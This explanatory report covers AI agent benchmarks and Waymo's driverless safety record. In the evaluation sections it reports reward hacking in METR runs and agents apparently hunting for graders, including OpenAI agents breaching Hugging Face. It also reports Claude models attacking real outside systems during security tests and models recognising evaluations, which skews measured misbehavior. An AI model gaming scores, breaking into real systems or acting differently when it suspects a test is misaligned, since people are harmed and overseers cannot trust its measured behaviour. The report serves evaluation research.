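A long horizon on METR's tasks doesn't carry over directly to office work. The tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while an employee's work often depends on earlier conversations and on judgements that no program can score. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, without help. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most on this work, rather than 27 hours.

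In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that at 80% success, horizons projected from METR's results are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one. He based the projections on a general index of AI ability, so the exact ratio is doubtful, but OpenAI's own figure also suggests a difference in that direction. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

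### Passing without doing the work

All these scores are reliable only if the program that marks the runs is correct. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. In some tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The correct result is an unchanged database, and an agent that never replies also leaves it unchanged.

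Repeating the runs doesn't expose this fault, because the do-nothing agent passes the same tasks every time, so its pass^8 is also 38%.

Zhu and colleagues also found that SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of software-repair tasks, uses too few tests, so some wrong repairs pass. They estimate that faults like these can make an agent's measured performance too high or too low by up to 100% in relative terms. Applying their checklist to a benchmark of security tasks reduced its overestimate of performance by 33%.

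Long tasks have a related problem called *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets the score without doing the job. METR checks its runs for this. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Without that check, the longest time-horizon estimates would be too high.

Other faults make agents look worse than they are. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Cuadron and colleagues found errors, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so they used only the other 26. Agents scored higher on those, and their confidence also looked more realistic, because wrong answer keys no longer made agents that were confident and right count as overconfident.

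An unreliable simulated customer can also lower an agent's pass^k, for example by leaving out an order number or changing its request halfway through. If this happened in 2% of conversations and always caused a failure, a perfect agent would average 98%, but its pass^8 would be only 0.98⁸, or about 85%.

Testers can check a test with little effort by running an agent that does nothing, having a person attempt every task, and reading a sample of passes as well as failures. The human replay in the junction tests had a similar purpose.

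### When the agent has to mark its own work

In ordinary use, no hidden grader catches an agent's mistakes, so the agent has to decide for itself when a job is finished. *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) tested this with programs for a small controller chip. Each agent received a description in plain English, wrote the program and could test it on a simulated chip connected to simulated equipment.

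In the easiest of the five tasks, the program controls a pump that fills a tank. It must switch the pump on when the level is below 30, switch it off when the level is above 80, and leave it unchanged in between. It must also switch the pump off if the sensor sends no reading for more than a second. An agent that tests its program only at levels 20 and 90 will see two correct results and may submit it, although the program could fail in the middle range or run the pump after the sensor has failed.

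The researchers varied how much feedback the agents received and ran seven models three times on each task. The table shows passes out of 15 for each of four models and out of 105 for all seven combined.

| Feedback | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.5 27B | Qwen3.5 35B | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One submission, no testing tools | 13 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 37 |
| One submission, agent runs its own tests | 14 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 39 |
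| Several submissions, each marked pass or fail | 15 | 12 | 9 | 8 | 48 |
| Several submissions, with details of each failure | 14 | 11 | 12 | 10 | 56 |

The second row is closest to unsupervised work. Letting the seven models run their own tests produced only two more passes in total than having them submit blind, a difference that could easily be chance. Hidden feedback helped more, especially for the weaker models. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen model could often repair a program once told what was wrong, but it was poor at finding the fault on its own.

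The last two rows also allowed repeated submissions, so part of their advantage comes from having several attempts instead of one, as in pass@k. The one-submission limit in the second row may not have held exactly, because the paper lists an average of more than one hidden evaluation per run for five of the seven models, including 12.7 for one small model.

GPT-5.4 ran its own tests an average of 2.6 times per task and passed 93% of its runs, while the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model ran tests 38.5 times and passed 13%. Success seems to depend on whether the tests cover the cases where the program is likely to be wrong, not on how often the agent runs them.

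GPT-5.4's one failure in the second row was on the hardest task, which it passed in two of three runs. It passed all three runs on four of the five tasks, so its pass^3 is 80%. With 15 runs, the 95% interval for its average success rate is 70% to 99%. Stronger models have since appeared and may well be better at checking their own work.

### Tests that reach the real world

A test can also fail by affecting people who have nothing to do with it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) discloses four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt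 at concealment.

The testers' mistake doesn't excuse the models' behaviour, because a deployed agent will also receive wrong information about its situation. But the mistake shows that testers need a barrier a model can't cross, even if they tell the model it is in a simulation.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in another security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Agents that look for the grader can therefore cause security breaches.

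After Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the institute examined whether models cause such harm only because they believe that nothing is real. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks didn't fall, although the model often called such an attack harmful when asked about it separately. The Claude models that controlled simulated robots showed a similar gap between written answers and actions.

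Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. In another of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

Suppose a hypothetical model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, testers will measure a misbehavior rate of 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 5%, or about 1.2%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of cases in deployment, it will misbehave in 4.6% of them, nearly four times the measured rate. Tests could also overstate misbehavior, since a model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would avoid if it thought people could get hurt.

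More realistic tests would reduce this error, but they are harder to contain. A test with live internet access includes the real websites and people that an agent will encounter in use, so the agent can harm them. A sealed copy of the web protects outsiders, but missing pages and invented companies can reveal that it is a test. In October 2026 Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Models may find the tests easier to recognise without that access.

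## Waymo: what hundreds of millions of driverless miles can and cannot show

A fleet in commercial service avoids the problem of unrealistic tests, because its passengers and the people around its cars are real. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the largest driving record of this kind in the US. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to Waymo's Safety Impact hub, a web page of crash statistics. The record is good evidence of how often the cars are in crashes that hurt people, but it provides little evidence about language-model reasoning, because that is only one part of the system.

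### What the language model does

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with three main parts. A fast encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser scanners) to locate objects. A slower VLM, trained using Google's Gemini and then on Waymo's own driving data, interprets unusual scenes from camera images. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path.

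In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning beside a clear lane. The fast encoder may detect enough space to drive past, while the VLM can signal that the car should turn around or take another route.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls these signals "hints" and explains that VLMs are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness. The full models are also too large for a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them. A separate program checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. This checker also uses AI, so it may make mistakes too. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026), Waymo's head of onboard software defended the extra parts by pointing out that even the largest models hallucinate.

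Waymo's 2026 conference slides list "rationales" among the VLM's outputs, but it is unclear from these accounts whether a car on the road writes any reasoning before it acts. The accounts also omit the VLM's response time, how often it changes the path, and how well the cars would drive without it. Outsiders therefore can't isolate the VLM's contribution in the way that the TacitVLA experiment isolated the contribution of reasoning in a smaller model. The crash record also reflects the work of remote staff, who can give a car information when it meets something confusing.

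### The case for a new release

Waymo tests each new version of its software against acceptance criteria before passengers ride with it. The main kinds of test have different strengths.

| Test | What happens | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario tests | The software faces a particular conflict, such as a car running a red light | Late or weak reactions to known dangers | Dangers nobody wrote a scenario for |
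| Closed-loop simulation | The software drives among simulated road users that react to it | Rare combinations of events, and old faults that return after an update | Faults that depend on details the simulator gets wrong |
| Closed courses | A real car meets staged hazards on private land | Problems with sensors, brakes and timing | Situations too varied or too large to stage |
| Supervised driving | A trained specialist sits at the wheel on public roads | Real situations that developers did not think of | Very rare failures |

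In scenario tests, Waymo compares its software with a model of a sober driver who is already watching the danger, which is a harder standard than the average driver. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of a human driver. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a test built from human crashes contains only situations that people handled badly, and a machine may fail in others.

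Waymo says it simulates tens of billions of miles a week, far more than it drives on roads. A separate model, the Critic, looks for bad driving in both simulated and real drives so that the driving model does not evaluate itself. However, Waymo builds the driving model, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model, so if the driving model misreads a row of cones, the Critic might misread it too. Human review and real driving are therefore important checks.

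Supervised driving takes place on real roads but covers a limited number of miles. If a failure occurs on average once in 5 million miles, a million supervised miles have only about an 18% chance of including it (1 − e^(−0.2)). The supervising specialist may also take over, and developers then have to simulate what the car would have done.

Waymo brings the evidence together in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. The argument supports it by dividing possible hazards into groups, each with its own criteria and evidence. For example, the evidence that cars stay out of closed lanes might include simulated closures, closures staged on a test track and records of supervised drives. A reviewer can then spot gaps, such as staged closures that all took place in daylight, but a safety case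 can't reveal a hazard that nobody listed. The hub outlines this process but doesn't give the thresholds a release has to meet, so readers can't judge how strict they are.

### How many miles are enough?

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Suppose the true failure rate is F per mile. The probability of driving n miles without a failure is

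(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nF)

If a fleet's failure rate is F per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a failure is about e^(−nF), which falls to 5% when nF is about 3. So if a fleet has driven n miles without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n per mile. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that.

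That is the best case because it assumes no deaths. With one death, the bound rises to about 4.74 ÷ n, and the fleet would need 435 million miles to meet the same standard. To measure a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles don't show that its cars match human drivers on deaths, even though the total is close to RAND's 275 million. RAND's figure applies only if nobody died, and Waymo's hub doesn't report fatal crashes separately because the company considers its mileage too small for a reliable comparison. RAND's figure is also based on driving across the whole country, including motorcycles, lorries and motorways.

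*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that less serious crashes allow a comparison with human drivers much sooner because they are more common. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on comparable streets. At that rate, less than a million miles without an injury crash would be enough for the comparison.

All these calculations assume a constant failure rate, which a software update can change. Earlier miles are still informative if the update has little effect on safety, but someone has to argue that this is the case. In early 2026 Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, a single release would need 69 weeks without a death to meet the RAND standard, and Waymo would very probably have replaced it by then. Injury crashes are more useful for checking a release because they are more frequent. In one week,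 the fleet would average about 15 at the human rate and 3 at Waymo's usual rate, so a very bad update should show up quickly.

### The crash record

The hub compares the number of crashes Waymo had with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The intervals below are calculated from the published results and account only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes.

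| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo's total | Expected for humans | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | About 80 | About 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | About 3 | About 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

These counts include crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault, and injuries to anyone involved. Reductions varied by city, from 65% fewer injury crashes in Los Angeles to 90% fewer in San Francisco. They also varied by crash type, with 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, so the totals don't show how often its car was hit from behind.

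Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, since a mile in central San Francisco is riskier than one in a quiet suburb. It also raises the number of injury crashes, because the federal road-safety agency NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are not reported to the police.

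The benchmark counts vehicles in crashes instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100 miles. A Waymo that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers. Comparing it with one crash in 200 miles would make it look twice as dangerous as they are.

### How well the comparison holds up

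Waymo has a stake in the result, and its own staff did much of the research. However, federal rules require it to file the crash reports, outsiders can download the data, and peer-reviewed journals have published the methods. The best answer to concerns about bias is an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than among human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The exception was Austin, where Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers.

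The 68% figure is consistent with Waymo's 82% because the study also counted less serious crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles that also found a larger reduction in injury crashes (80%) than in police-reported crashes (55%).

Differences in reporting could exaggerate the gap, because the correction for unreported human crashes is a national estimate and may be wrong for these cities. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The 82% reduction in airbag crashes does not depend on the correction. The difference in injury crashes would disappear only if the human benchmark were more than five times too high.

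The choice of roads is a more serious limit. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The weighting by area helps make the comparison fair on those streets, but the result still can't be extended to snow, country roads or freeways. The weighting also doesn't adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night.

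Beating the average driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) argued for comparison with a driver who is behaving safely. Nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so their crash rate is hard to calculate. If it were half the average, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be 64% lower than theirs.

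Another weakness is that the hub combines every software version. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% in Waymo's *From the road* (2026), which covered about 220 million miles, and 82% again at 271 million. Four fifths of the miles in the second figure were already in the first, so the match is weak evidence that the crash rate stayed the same. If the rate had doubled in the newest fifth, the overall reduction would have fallen only to about 79%.

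The statistics also leave out harm that occurs without a crash. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to The Verge Today. Federal crash reports rarely include such delays, so the delays don't affect the 82% figure.

### Repeated failures

Waymo has issued several recalls since late 2025. A recall is a formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect, and for a robotaxi the remedy is usually new software.

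| Recall filed | Situation | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | A school bus with flashing lights | Stopped or began to stop, then drove on before the bus had finished |
| May 2026 | A flooded lane on a faster road | Slowed down but did not always stop |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | Drove past closure signs or between cones |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | Entered them again |
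| November 2026 | Police directing traffic | Did not stay stopped for hand signals |

The school bus defect described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) shows that a correct first action is not enough, because the car stopped and then set off again too early. A test that showed the model a school bus and asked what to do could have marked "stop" as right and missed this error.

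Waymo's failures in construction zones came in clusters. The Washington Times (2026) reported that one car entered a freeway construction zone in Phoenix on April 11 and five more did on April 19. Another seven drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. Waymo paused its freeway rides, recalled 3,871 cars, and later resumed the service.

At least eight more incidents followed between October 1 and November 6. According to the recall notice cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), Waymo updated its software on November 6 to keep cars away from closed lanes. A few days later, three more cars entered a closure marked with cones. This appears to be the incident on Route 101 near Burlingame that led California to act. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) dates it to November 5, the day before the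 update, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* also places it in the following week. If the later date is right, the update did not solve the problem.

In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from the state's freeways from November 11, calling its driverless operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. The company stressed that the California incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026).

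The hand-signal recall is the most relevant to language-model reasoning. In August, Waymo used a police officer's hand signals as its example of a scene where VLMs are crucial. Three months later it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars because they might not stay stopped for such signals, as Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The VLM may have misread the officer, given its hint too late or been overruled by another part of the system, but Waymo has not published enough to tell which.

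### How a safe average can hide a dangerous situation

An injury rate per mile gives little weight to rare situations. Suppose, hypothetically, that Waymo's cars meet a certain kind of road closure once in a million miles and drive into half of them. Over 271 million miles, they would drive into about 136 closures. If one in 50 of those incidents injured somebody, the crash total would rise from 183 to about 186, and the reduction compared with human drivers would still round to 82%. But the risk to a road worker behind the cones depends on the 50% chance that an approaching Waymo will drive in.

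The real construction incidents affect the 82% figure even less, because the benchmark covers only surface streets and a car that enters a closure without hitting anything doesn't add to the crash count. The DMV's order is therefore consistent with Waymo's crash record.

Robotaxis with the same software are also likely to make the same mistakes, which probably explains why five cars entered construction zones in one day. When one human driver misreads a road closure, the next may well get it right. The confidence intervals above assume that crashes are independent, so they may be too narrow for a fleet in which one fault can cause several crashes in a night.

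A record of how many closures Waymo's cars met and how many they handled correctly would help show whether the company has fixed how they handle closures, while more ordinary miles would add little. By the 3 ÷ n rule, 300 varied closures without an error would put the failure rate below about 1%, provided the software stayed the same.

The DMV similarly says it will lift the restriction when Waymo demonstrates that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. By mid-November the DMV had given no timeline, and Waymo's rides on city streets continue.
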